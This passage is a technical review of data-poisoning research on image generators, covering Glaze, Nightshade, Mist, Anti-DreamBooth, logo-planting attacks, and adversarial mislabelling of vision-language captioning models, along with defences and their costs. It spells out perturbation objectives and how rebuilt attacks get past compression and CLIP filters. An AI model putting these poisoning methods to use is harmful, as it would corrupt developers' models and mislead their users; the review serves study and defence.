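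The method relies on the noise that diffusion training already adds. Fine detail makes up only a small part of the signal in a natural image, so noise hides it first. With enough noise, a blurred photo and a sharp one are almost indistinguishable, and the model can safely learn overall composition from the blurred one. At low noise levels, where the difference shows, training requires better examples. Some of these can come from small patches of otherwise unsuitable pictures, because restoring fine detail depends mostly on nearby pixels.

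This tolerance probably doesn't extend to Nightshade. A blurred dog still has the latent of a dog with some detail missing, whereas a successful Nightshade image of a dog has a latent that resembles a cat's. If the resemblance includes the cat's overall shape, it will remain visible under heavy noise, when the model relies most on the caption. The result also depends on a special training method, so it does not show that ordinary training can use the same pictures without harming the model.

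### Random errors against coordinated ones

Shan and colleagues used the principle that consistent examples outweigh varied ones for Nightshade, and it would also explain why random caption errors do so little harm. Images wrongly captioned "dog" may show harbours, cakes or lorries, so each kind of error has little effect on what the model learns about dogs, whereas a hundred poisoned images with that caption all shift it towards cats.

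Liu and Jin found some direct support for this when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on data with random errors in the words it had to predict. When there were as many wrong words as right ones, training failed at the normal batch size but worked with batches twelve times larger. A larger batch averages more examples before each change to the weights, so the effects of random errors cancel out while those of correct words add up. Averaging would not remove the effect of poisoned examples that all shift the weights in the same direction.

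The best available comparison for image generators is between the CC3M models and the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch. All are latent diffusion models trained on pictures from the same source, and both teams computed FID using MSCOCO prompts.

| | Random errors | Coordinated poison |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3.3 million pairs | 1 million pairs plus poison |
| False pairs | up to about 250,000 (7.5%) | 10,000 (1%) |
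| Words affected | all, at random | 100 nouns, each with one wrong target |
| Kind of false pair | ordinary picture, swapped caption | altered picture, true caption |
| Correct pairs | fewer, because errors replaced them | unchanged |
| Images scored | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| FID | better than clean | worse, from 17.2 to 22.5 |
| CLIP score | better than clean | worse, from 0.31 to 0.29 |

The 10,000 coordinated pairs caused clear damage, while up to 25 times as many random ones caused none on these measures. Differences in the number of images scored or in the guidance setting are unlikely to reverse this result, and the clean models had similar FIDs (17.2 for one team and 19.9 for the other). The fraction of false pairs in a training set is evidently a poor guide to how much harm they do.

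The comparison doesn't prove that direction is the reason, however, because the poison was also more concentrated. Random swaps at 7.5 per cent make about 7.5 per cent of the captions wrong for every word. The poison made up only 1 per cent of the whole set but a far larger share of the images for the words it targeted. If CC3M has the same mix of words as LAION-Aesthetic, a typical noun appears in fewer than 400 of a million captions, so 100 poisoned images would be at least 20 per cent of that noun's images. Chen and colleagues tested random corruption only up to 20 per cent, which is well above the range they call slight.

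Altered images may also do harm that swapped captions cannot. Every swapped caption in CC3M was paired with an ordinary photo, so the denoiser still learned from normal latents. Nightshade's latents fall between those of two pictures, and a model that learns to produce them might generate worse images whatever the caption.

The idea of a single direction also doesn't fully explain damage to the whole model. Each of the 100 nouns had its own wrong target, so the poison was consistent for any one noun but varied across nouns. Ding and colleagues and Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to conflict between false and true pairs. But Alignment Difficulty, Ding and colleagues' proposed measure of that conflict, ranks the two cases wrongly. Its main term counts how many pictures fail to match their captions, regardless of direction. If every false pair counts as a complete mismatch,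 that term is about 0.06 for the random errors and 0.008 for the poison, yet the poisoned model got worse. Ding and colleagues caution against comparing the measure across datasets, but a sevenfold gap the wrong way round suggests that it leaves out something important.

A cleaner test would train the same model on CC3M four times, each time with 10,000 false pairs. The first run would scatter them at random, and the second would confine them to 100 nouns, each paired with random wrong pictures. The third would pair each noun with ordinary photos of a single wrong target, and the fourth would replace those photos with Nightshade images. Comparing the runs would separate the effects of concentrating the errors, giving each noun a consistent wrong target, and altering the pixels. At Chen and colleagues' pace of 7.5 days per model on eight GPUs, the four runs would take a month, but nobody appears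 to have published such an experiment.

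## Altered images in small fine-tuning sets: Glaze and similar tools

Someone who wants a generator to copy one illustrator usually fine-tunes a base model on perhaps twenty of the illustrator's pictures. The fine-tuned model is a much easier target than the base model because almost everything it learns about the illustrator comes from those few files. If the illustrator altered all of them before posting, the concept share is 100 per cent and no clean pictures counteract the altered ones.

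Fine-tuning also helps the artist by repeating each image many times. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned each model on four photos, two at a time for 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each photo about 500 times. A base model may train on a picture only a few times.

The experiments mostly use one of three fine-tuning methods. *DreamBooth* retrains the denoiser, and often the text encoder, until a rare string such as "sks" stands for the new subject. *LoRA* keeps the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *Textual inversion* learns a vector for one made-up word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

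### How Glaze shifts a style

Nightshade took its method of altering pixels from Glaze, which the same Chicago group released earlier in 2023. Nightshade makes the encoder represent a picture of a dog as a cat, while Glaze tries to change only the style. *Glaze* (2023) explains that older tools, made to defeat face recognition, shift all of a picture's features. A generator's encoder retains enough information to rebuild the whole picture, so those tools waste much of the permitted change on features unrelated to style, such as shapes and positions.

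Glaze works in three steps.

1. It picks a target style T that is clearly different from the artist's own. In the tests it had 1,119 candidates, ranked by how far their encoded pictures lay from the artist's, and chose at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. A style-transfer model redraws the artwork x in the target style. The result, Ω(x, T), might be the same mountain range as Van Gogh would have painted it.
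3. Glaze searches for the perturbation δ that gives the lowest value of

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ is the image encoder, and the second term penalises visible changes, as in Nightshade. The limit p was 0.05, slightly stricter than Nightshade's 0.07. Because the two pictures show the same scene, their encodings differ mostly in style, so the perturbation mainly changes the encoded style.

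A partial change of style is enough to spoil the imitation. A face recogniser gives the same name until the encoding crosses a boundary, but a generator's output changes gradually, so a small shift in the encoding produces a blend of two styles, such as a realist portrait with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes.

The team tested Glaze on four working artists, who supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures each, and on 195 historical painters with 30 pictures each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80 per cent of each artist's pictures (about 21 to 27). Other artists compared four imitations with four originals and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. With Glaze, 93 to 94 per cent called the protection successful or very successful, compared with 4 to 5 per cent without it. The figure stayed above 90 per cent when the artist and the person training the model used different encoders, and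 was about 92 per cent on scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model and training method the team did not know.

These figures date from early 2023 and describe the first version of the software. The ratings also count any poor imitation as a success, whether the style moved towards the target or the picture was just ugly. Either result suits the artist, but an attack on a concept in a base model requires the first, in which the model learns a false association. According to Shan, an attack on base models that was adapted from Glaze needed about 800 images to corrupt one concept. Nightshade, which adds a careful choice of captions and anchor images, needed about 100. Twenty or so glazed pictures can therefore spoil a fine-tuned model and still be far too few to affect the base model it came from.

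### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Glaze has a destination for each picture. Anti-DreamBooth, which Le and colleagues designed to stop people from making fake photos of a particular person, only tries to make training go badly. It looks for the perturbation that makes the denoiser's error as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ), while the change to each pixel stays under a limit

The weights of the derivative model, θ, will depend on the altered photos, so Le and colleagues compute the perturbations in rounds. In each round, they briefly train a stand-in model on clean photos of the person, compute perturbations against it, and then train another copy on the altered photos. The next round starts from that copy.

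The test used photos of 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photos. A face detector found no face in 63 per cent of the images generated by models fine-tuned on altered photos, compared with 7 per cent for models fine-tuned on clean ones. When it found a face, the average similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 with clean photos to 0.33 with altered ones. In a study with 40 participants, the average number of good-quality images out of six dropped from 4.72 to 0.42.

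Le and colleagues also tried steering all the photos towards a single target image, hoping that a shared direction would stop the perturbations from cancelling out. This barely worked. The detector failed on 7 per cent of images, the same as with no protection. The result may not apply to Nightshade, which also depends on a shared direction, because Le and colleagues steered the denoiser's output, while Nightshade and Glaze steer the encoder's. An attack on the encoder did very well in a later comparison.

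Sources differ on how to classify Mist, another tool from 2023. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as an attack on the denoising process that leaves more visible marks than Glaze does. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, list it among methods that attack both the encoder and the denoiser.

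The evidence for Mist is also harder to weigh, because *Mist* (2023) supports its claims with example images rather than success rates. The paper covers textual inversion, DreamBooth, scenario.gg and the editing of existing pictures, with changes of up to 17 brightness levels out of 255. In its comparison, Mist was the only method that still worked after cropping and resizing.

### When some of the pictures are clean

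An artist who installs Glaze usually has years of unaltered work online, so a fine-tuning set may well contain both altered and unaltered images. Le and colleagues tested such mixtures by varying how many photos they altered in a set of four.

| Altered photos | Clean photos | No face detected | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
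| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

One clean photo restored a third of the lost similarity, and two restored two thirds. With three clean photos, the remaining altered one made almost no difference. Le and colleagues describe the defence as still effective when half of the photos are altered, which is fair for image quality but overstates the effect on likeness.

Glaze's developers reported a much smaller decline. When artists could glaze only a quarter of the pictures in the set, or about six in a typical test, raters still judged the protection successful in 87 per cent of ratings.

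The two results are hard to reconcile. The measures may explain part of the gap, since a face either resembles someone or doesn't, while a style can seem wrong in many ways. But the raters almost never called the protection successful when there was none, so they were not simply lenient. Another possibility is that Glaze's pictures all push towards the same target style and so have more influence than their number suggests, as Nightshade's do. Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations have no common target, so a few clean photos may be enough to show the model what the person looks like. Testing both tools on the same sets would settle this, but neither team did.

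### Cleaning the pictures before training

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested whether someone copying a style could get around Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with low-effort, mostly off-the-shelf techniques, such as enlarging a picture with an AI upscaler. After a user study in which people judged the resulting imitations, the researchers concluded that all the protections were easy to bypass and gave artists a false sense of security.

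Noisy upscaling was the method that worked best against Glaze. It adds random noise to a picture, which masks the perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to replace the damaged parts with plausible detail.

Glaze's developers had tried something similar in 2023 and found that protection stayed above 85 per cent. They added noise to the training pictures or compressed them, fine-tuned the model on the degraded pictures, and then ran a denoiser or an upscaler on the images it generated. Hönig and colleagues instead repaired the pictures before fine-tuning, so the model trained on something closer to the original art.

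The Glaze team confirmed much of this in a public reply. In their own tests, noisy upscaling significantly affected version 1 and somewhat affected version 2.0. They first used their own implementation, and acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures. They pointed out that the method removes some of the original art along with the perturbation, and that this loss matters most for faces, textured work and high contrast. Flat colours and smooth surfaces are easier to restore, as are styles the base model already knows well, such as anime. The team released version 2.1 with quick changes to resist the method and promised a stronger update.

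Hönig and colleagues urged people to develop protections that don't rely on technology. The Glaze team disagreed, comparing their tool to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways through. They said artists could update the software and glaze their pictures again. But unlike an updated spam filter, which protects every later message, a new version of Glaze does nothing for copies of a picture that people have already saved. Someone who wants to copy the style can keep the old file and wait for a better way to remove the protection.

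Some of the weakness was visible in earlier results. In tests by Le and colleagues, fairly strong JPEG compression raised the generated images' similarity to the person from 0.33 to 0.59, close to the 0.63 of an unprotected model, though they wrote that compression weakened their protection only slightly. The protection still lowered the images' scores on a general measure of quality, but it had mostly stopped hiding the person.

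### Which part of training the poison disrupts

Styborski and colleagues examined how such perturbations interfere with textual inversion. The denoiser estimates the noise at levels numbered from 0 (no noise) to 1,000 (only noise). At level 0 the picture contains none of the noise, so the best guess is zero whatever the caption says. At level 1,000 the input is the noise, so the model only has to return it. Most of the learning about the new word happens at low to middle levels, up to about 600, and none happens at either extreme.

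Tools that raise the denoiser's error have the same bias, because they compute their perturbations from that error. Styborski and colleagues measured the error on 1,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, with and without perturbations from one such tool. The perturbations raised the error at low to middle noise levels and left it unchanged at high ones.

The perturbations also draw learning away from the subject. Training on clean photos of a toy reduced the error mostly on the toy, but training on poisoned photos reduced it equally across the image, so the model learned to associate the new word with the whole noisy picture.

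These findings suggested three changes to training: compressing the pictures as JPEGs, training only at higher noise levels, and counting errors only near the subject. The team tried them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six poisons. The figures below show how closely the generated images resembled the real subject, measured with the image-recognition model DINOv2.

| Poison | What it does | Normal training | JPEG only | Higher noise only | All three changes |
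|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ADM+ | Raises the denoiser's error | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ADM− | Lowers the denoiser's error | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| SDS+ | Raises the error, by another method | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| SDS− | Lowers the error, by another method | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| EA | Shifts the encoder's output to a fixed image | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
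| DA | Disrupts the full denoising sequence | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Average of the six | – | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The three changes together restored learning completely, without an extra network to clean the pictures. JPEG compression alone recovered nearly two thirds of what was lost. Training at higher noise levels had almost no effect on average, because it helped against the two poisons that raise the error but worsened results against three of the others. The explanation based on noise levels therefore seems to fit only some of the poisons.

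The encoder attack, EA, matters most for judging Nightshade and Glaze because it works the same way they do. Under normal training it was as damaging as any of the other attacks, and avoiding low noise levels hardly reduced the damage. This makes sense if the false image affects the overall composition, which remains visible under heavier noise.

EA was also the only poison that severely harmed LoRA, where the similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.11, compared with an average of 0.27 for all six poisons. Another fine-tuning method, CustomDiffusion, normally crops and rescales the training pictures, and with that step the six poisons together lowered the score only from 0.35 to 0.33. A poison that ruins textual inversion may therefore do very little to someone who uses a different fine-tuning method.

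Changing the base model mattered even more. Perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 still worked on version 2.1, reducing the average similarity from 0.41 to 0.16. On Stable Diffusion XL the average fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, and EA alone brought it to 0.30. Styborski and colleagues don't know why. The result seems at odds with the Nightshade team's successful transfer tests, which included XL. The tests differ in many ways, but this one suggests that perturbations don't carry over to XL just because its encoder is similar to the older ones.

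### Logos in the training pictures

Poison can also change a fine-tuned model without making its pictures worse. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) added small logos to training pictures, for example on a backpack or a chair, and left the captions unchanged. The attack doesn't need to fool an encoder, because the logo is actually in the picture. The model learns that pictures of this kind tend to contain the logo and starts adding it to new ones, even when the prompt doesn't mention a logo.

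The researchers used two sets, one of 3,000 varied images from Midjourney and one of 78 tarot cards in a single style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on each set with LoRA and averaged the results for eight invented logos.

| Share of pictures with the logo | Outputs with the logo, 3,000 images | Outputs with the logo, 78 images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
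| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo appeared in new images roughly half as often as in the training set. Its frequency depended on the share of training pictures that contained it, as one would expect when the model trains on every picture many times. The size of the set made little difference, although one set was almost 40 times larger than the other. Image quality hardly changed: the CLIP score was 0.313 with logos in every picture and 0.314 without, and on the tarot cards a measure of style similarity fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

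Much smaller shares of altered images were enough when the logo was paired with a particular word. Jang and colleagues put logos only on pictures of backpacks, then asked the model for backpacks. When 1 per cent of the whole set had logos, 8.5 per cent of the generated images contained one. This rose to 48.5 per cent when 5 per cent of the set had logos, and to 78.5 per cent when 25 per cent did. Because only backpack pictures had logos, even 5 per cent of the whole set could be a large share of the backpack pictures.

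The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth rely on a hidden signal that compression may destroy, but a model will still learn to draw a logo that survives compression. The attack doesn't stop anyone from copying an artist's style, so for artists it resembles a watermark more than a defence.

Jang and colleagues also tried using Nightshade to plant logos and found it unsuitable. In their account, it alters every dog image towards the same cat picture, and the model then draws that one cat whatever else is in the prompt. With varied cat pictures, the attack either failed or lowered the image quality. Shan and colleagues, however, had used a different cat picture for each caption and reported high success rates. Jang and colleagues support their criticism with example images but no success rates, so it is more a reason to repeat the experiment than a refutation.

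### From a few pictures to a base model

The table brings together the fine-tuning tests that give both a number of images and a measured result.

| Study | Images in the set | Share altered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glaze* | about 21–27 | 100% | 93–94% rated the protection successful (4–5% without it) |
| *Glaze* | about 21–27 | 25% | 87% rated the protection successful |
| Le and colleagues | 4 | 100% | similarity to the person 0.33 (0.63 if clean) |
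| Le and colleagues | 4 | 25% | similarity to the person 0.61 |
| Styborski and colleagues | 5 | 100% | similarity to the object 0.18 (0.44 if clean), 0.45 after changes to training |
| Jang and colleagues | 78 | 25–100% | logo in 14–40% of outputs |
| Jang and colleagues | 3,000 | 25–100% | logo in 11–45% of outputs |

Every share in the table is at least 25 per cent, and Anti-DreamBooth had almost no effect even at 25 per cent. In pretraining, the altered share of a common subject would probably be far smaller. Failure also means something different in fine-tuning, where a spoiled model has failed to learn one new thing and its owner can delete it and go back to the base model. After textual inversion, the owner only has to delete one bad word vector. Altered images can cause these failures without overcoming what a model has learned from hundreds of thousands of clean pictures.

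An artist's own name may be an exception. If someone started posting recently and glazed everything, nearly all the pictures linked to that name could be altered, even in a training set of billions. The base model might then learn the wrong style for that artist, or learn no style from so few pictures. None of these experiments tested that case, and a wrong style for one little-known artist would not make the base model noticeably worse.

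The failures don't fully apply to Nightshade either. Someone with twenty pictures can clean each one, check the result and try again. But at one second of GPU time per picture, cleaning MOSS-Image's 3 billion would take 95 years on a single GPU, or about five weeks on a thousand. In addition, many of the perturbations that failed were attacks on the denoiser, which Nightshade doesn't use.

The encoder attack is the closest comparison, and its result is less comforting for artists. A developer can JPEG-compress even billions of pictures at very little cost, and compression alone recovered almost two thirds of the loss that attack caused. A developer can also tolerate some loss of detail that would ruin an imitation of a painter's brushwork, because the model only needs to keep associating "dog" with dogs. But that attack used one fixed pattern as its target and a different limit on visible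 changes, and its subjects were single objects in sets of a few photos. Tests on Nightshade images are needed to show whether compression weakens Nightshade as much.

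## Attacking the models that write the captions

In most of the experiments so far, each picture kept its original caption. Developers of base models now usually replace every caption in the training set with a new one written by a *captioning model*, typically a vision-language model (VLM) that takes in a picture and produces text. This removes most false captions, but anyone who can fool the captioning model can, in effect, write captions for the training set.

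### How machines took over the captions

OpenAI set the pattern for model-written captions in 2023 with DALL-E 3. Developers had relied on alt text, which is often useless. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues give the example of a picture of a quilt with an iron on it, whose alt text read "is he finished...just about!". They built their own captioning model, taught it to describe the background, colours and visible text as well as the main subject, and used it to recaption the whole training set.

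To test whether machine captions helped, OpenAI researchers trained otherwise identical generators on about a billion examples each, changing only the captions. The generators trained with machine captions matched prompts better, and their scores rose with the share of machine captions up to 95 per cent, the highest share tested. The researchers trained DALL-E 3 on that mix, with original captions for the other 5 per cent. The original captions help to stop the generator from picking up the captioning model's habits, such as starting every description with "a".

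Wu and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is the main study of attacks on captioning, looked up how 13 well-known generators were trained. For three of them (Stable Diffusion XL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX), they found nothing concrete about the training data or the captions. Of the other ten, nine trained at least partly on pictures from the internet. The two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, didn't use machine captions, but all eight from DALL-E 3 onwards used captions written by a vision-language model (VLM). OpenAI and Google used in-house captioning models, while the other six generators relied on public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

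More recent reports fit the same pattern. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats captioning by VLM as the industry standard. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-VL, a public model, as an example of the kind of captioner its developers used. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an open generator entirely on long captions from Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) captioned about 100 million pictures with a smaller version of Qwen3-VL.

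Captions have become more elaborate. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline with one component that reads text in the picture and another that identifies characters, landmarks, brands and artworks. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes "knowledge captions", which add background information. *SeFi-Image* takes a more cautious approach, instructing its captioning model to describe only what is visible and to leave out anything doubtful.

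### False captions vanish, altered pictures mostly survive

Suppose an attacker posts a photo of a cat with the alt text "a dog in the park". The captioning model writes "a cat in a park", which makes the pair correct. With DALL-E 3's mix, the training program still uses the false caption one time in twenty. The other nineteen times, the picture helps teach the image generator what a cat looks like. Developers who keep more of the web text also keep more poisoned captions, and *Wan-Image* (2026) lists raw web captions as one of its three main caption types.

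Recaptioning also defeats Kudurru, a program that sends scrapers the wrong images, because the developer captions whatever images arrive. It also defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain to exploit the captions attached to its URLs, because the developer replaces those captions.

Recaptioning weakens Nightshade much less. Nightshade computes the perturbation against the generator's image encoder, and the captioning model uses a different encoder, so the new caption for an altered image of a dog usually still contains "dog". Shan and colleagues recaptioned a poisoned training set with BLIP, an early captioning model, and attack success fell by less than 6 percentage points.

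That test may slightly overstate how well Nightshade works against current recaptioning. Recaptioning replaces the carefully chosen captions that seem to give the tool much of its strength. BLIP writes short sentences, while Zeng and colleagues' captions are whole paragraphs that describe the lawn, the fence and the light as well as the dog. Nobody appears to have repeated the BLIP test with captions of that length.

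### A statue that the captioning model calls a cat

Wu and colleagues attacked the captioning model itself, a method they call *adversarial mislabeling*. An attacker might, for example, want prompts for a cat to produce statues.

1. They take an ordinary photo of a statue and an ordinary photo of a cat.
2. They search for a perturbation δ that will

 minimise the distance between φ(statue + δ) and φ(cat), while no pixel value changes by more than 16 out of 255

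Here φ is the captioning model's image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language half to describe. The attackers post the altered picture of the statue. People see a statue, but φ turns the picture into numbers that resemble a cat's, so the language half writes something like "a cat sitting on a window sill". The developer then trains a generator on the statue picture with that caption.

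The developer's own software thus produces dirty-label poison. The generator's encoder represents the statue correctly, so the attacker needs to know only about the captioning model, not the generator.

This attack lets artists target words for things they don't depict. With Nightshade, somebody who paints dragons corrupts "dragon", but here a sculptor's pictures corrupt "cat", and a landscape painter's could too. That would make it easier for artists to coordinate, since they would only have to agree on a word, whatever their pictures showed.

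The team tried the attack on three public captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with 25 pairs of concepts from each of two image collections. A caption counted as a success only if it mentioned the cat, did not mention the statue and, according to CLIP, matched the cat photo better than the statue photo. On average, the attack succeeded on 72 per cent of the altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 91 per cent of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that LAION pictures, which often show one object on a white background, have less detail in which to hide a perturbation. Rewording the instruction to the captioning model made almost no difference.

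More recently, *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) also fooled captioning models, making them produce a chosen caption 94 to 96 per cent of the time by changing about 1.2 per cent of the image.

### How much poison the generators received

Wu and colleagues then trained four generators on the mislabelled pictures. The table shows the results of an attack on 25 words at once. The number of passes is calculated from the batch sizes and each model's 5,000 training steps.

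| Generator | Training | Pairs in the set | Poison count per word | Poison fraction, all words | Passes over the set | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | updated | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | about 100 | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | updated | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | about 50 | 94% |
| FLUX | updated | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | about 26 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from scratch | about 500,000 | 500 | 2.5% | about 5 | 97% |

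The poisoned share of each concept's pictures has to be estimated. The team sorted each picture under a single concept and drew the attacked words at random from the 100 most common, so an average attacked word should account for at most about 1 per cent of the clean pictures. If the clean part of the update was a random sample, it contained at most 94 pictures for such a word, and the 125 poisoned pictures made up at least 57 per cent of the word's total. In the model trained from scratch, the share was at least 9 per cent, and about half if the word was as rare as "dog" is in LAION-Aesthetic.

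In the three updates, poisoned pictures probably outnumbered clean ones for each attacked word, and the models trained on all of them dozens of times. This is called continued training, but the number of repetitions looks more like fine-tuning on an artist's portfolio. Smaller doses still worked under these conditions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58 per cent of the time with 25 poisoned pictures per word and 82 per cent with 50, compared with 9 per cent without poison.

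The from-scratch result should be better evidence about pretraining, but it lacks a clean model for comparison. Training from scratch took ten days on one GPU, so the team trained only the poisoned model. A model trained for five passes over half a million images may draw many things badly even without poison, and those failures would also count as attack successes. The 9 per cent baseline doesn't account for them because it comes from a fully pretrained version of Stable Diffusion. The poison very likely did harm, but if a clean model would also have performed poorly, the 97 per cent figure overstates the poison's effect.

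The team also reports that mislabelled pictures are more potent than the ordinary pictures with false captions it used for comparison. On the photo collection, they were more potent by ten percentage points against Stable Diffusion 2.1, but on the two larger models the difference was only a point either way.

The counts above include only pictures for which the attack on the captioning model succeeded. At the 72 per cent success rate for LAION pictures, an attacker would have to get about 174 pictures into the training set to end up with 125 bad captions.

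### Captioning models the attacker can't download

A perturbation computed for one captioning model rarely works on another. When Wu and colleagues tried this, fewer than 1 per cent of the perturbed images fooled the second model. They then computed each perturbation against eight public CLIP-type encoders at once, hoping it would also fool models outside that set.

| Captioning model | Pictures mislabelled | Attack success on the generator |
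|---|---|---|
| BLIP-3 | 81% | – |
| LLaVA | 73% | – |
| CogVLM | 19% | – |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 73% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 82% |

The team attributes CogVLM's resistance to its newer encoder, which was trained differently. The last two rows are commercial services whose inner workings the team couldn't see. For those, the team kept the pictures that had worked, 125 for each of four words, and updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with the services' own captions.

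So the success rates of 73 and 82 per cent apply to an attacker who has already discarded the failures. That is realistic against a public service, because captions cost $0.60 per thousand from Microsoft and $1.50 from Google, and the team needed only about five queries per picture. But the attack had worked best on these four words in earlier tests, so it would probably succeed less often on a typical word. Wu and colleagues told both companies about the attack, and Microsoft replied that it judged the work to have no security impact.

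### Defences and their effect on the captions

A developer can clean a copy of each picture for the captioning model and still train the generator on the original, so the cleaning does not reduce image quality, provided the captions stay accurate. Cleaning with JPEG compression at first stopped all of the mislabelling. Wu and colleagues then redesigned the attack to simulate the compression while computing the perturbation. The table gives attack success on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

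| Treatment before captioning | Original attack | Rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 58% | 86% |

A CLIP filter, which discards pairs whose picture and caption don't match, also worked well only against the original attack, where it removed every poisoned pair along with 5 per cent of the clean ones. The rebuilt attack also raised the CLIP match between the picture and its false caption, and the filter caught only 6 per cent of the poisoned pairs. Filters for ugly pictures or clumsy captions had never worked, because the pictures looked normal and the captions were well written, though they described something else.

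The rebuilt attack assumes that the attacker knows the developer's defences in detail, which an artist never will. More worrying for developers, the pictures made against eight encoders also resisted compression, blur and noise, although the team hadn't designed them to do so, and 70 to 83 per cent were still mislabelled. Those rates are higher than the share that originally fooled the commercial services, so they presumably cover only pictures that had already worked.

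Ordinary data preparation might also interfere with the attack. Zeng and colleagues crop each picture to a square and shrink large ones to 512 by 512 pixels before captioning. Wu and colleagues did not test either step as a defence.

The strongest defence tested was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. It left only 1.7 per cent of the altered pictures mislabelled, but it also blurred details that the captioning model needs. The average CLIP similarity between clean pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the dataset dropped below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding pairs. A generator updated on clean pictures with these captions performed badly, drawing no birds when prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea.

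DiffPure is also slow. Processing 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX card, or about 45 seconds each. The purifying model was trained on ImageNet. A newer one might work faster and alter the pictures less, which would matter for cleaning altered images in general.

### Does the contest make training more expensive?

Wu and colleagues expect attackers and developers to keep countering each other's methods, and think this is likely to raise the overall cost of training on scraped images. The group makes the same economic argument for Nightshade. However, the only large cost they measured is DiffPure's, and a developer would use DiffPure only if cheaper methods failed.

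An obvious method that needs fewer resources is to use several captioning models. The team tested a version based on Nvidia's SANA generator, in which three models captioned each picture and a program chose one caption. When the program always chose the caption with the best CLIP match, 99 per cent of the altered pictures got a false caption, because the rebuilt attack had raised that score. When it chose more or less at random, the figure fell to 38 per cent, about what one would expect if the attack had fooled one of the three models. Attack success was still 60 per cent, which is less surprising given that about 48 of the 125 altered pictures still had false captions.

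Choosing one caption from three ignores whether the models agree, though. If two models describe a statue and the third describes a cat, the developer can drop the picture or keep the majority's description. This check should catch nearly all perturbations that carry over to another model less than 1 per cent of the time. Its success against the version made for eight encoders would depend on which models the developer used, because that version usually fooled both LLaVA and BLIP-3 but seldom CogVLM. Wu and colleagues did not test agreement between captioning models, and no one else seems to have published such a test for this attack.

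Some developers already have the captions this defense needs. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released 103.8 million images with captions from several models (Florence-2, InternVL3, ShareGPT4V and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), though they did this to get varied descriptions, not to defend against poisoning. For most of their datasets, Zeng and colleagues used several captions from the same model. That would help much less, because a perturbation that fools the encoder once will probably fool it every time.

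The computing time needed to run another captioning model varies widely. Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned their whole collection in about 1,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, six times as many pictures, roughly the size of LAION-Aesthetic, would take 9,000 hours. That is 6 per cent of the 150,000 used to train the first Stable Diffusion, although the captioning ran on faster chips. Aubin and colleagues used far more for a similar number of pictures, about 138,000 GPU-hours, or 79 per cent of their total of 175,000. But they used several models, some of them larger, and wrote mostly long captions. A developer who only wants a second model to check whether a picture shows a cat can use a small one and short captions, so the lower figure is the better guide. The attack would therefore make training somewhat more expensive, but not nearly enough to make a company license its pictures instead.

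Developers can also keep the captioning model secret, as OpenAI and Google already do. The attacker then can't check which pictures work, but can still post more of them. If 42 per cent of pictures get false captions from an unknown model, as with Microsoft's, an attacker can get 125 false captions by posting about 300 pictures, even without knowing which ones worked. At CogVLM's 19 per cent, it would take about 660.

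Keeping a model secret also protects it less if part of it is public. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can craft images using an open model, then use them against any system with the same vision encoder. In one of its examples, a captioning model describes a tank as an ambulance. A company that fine-tunes only the language half of a public model hasn't hidden the encoder, which is the part this attack targets.

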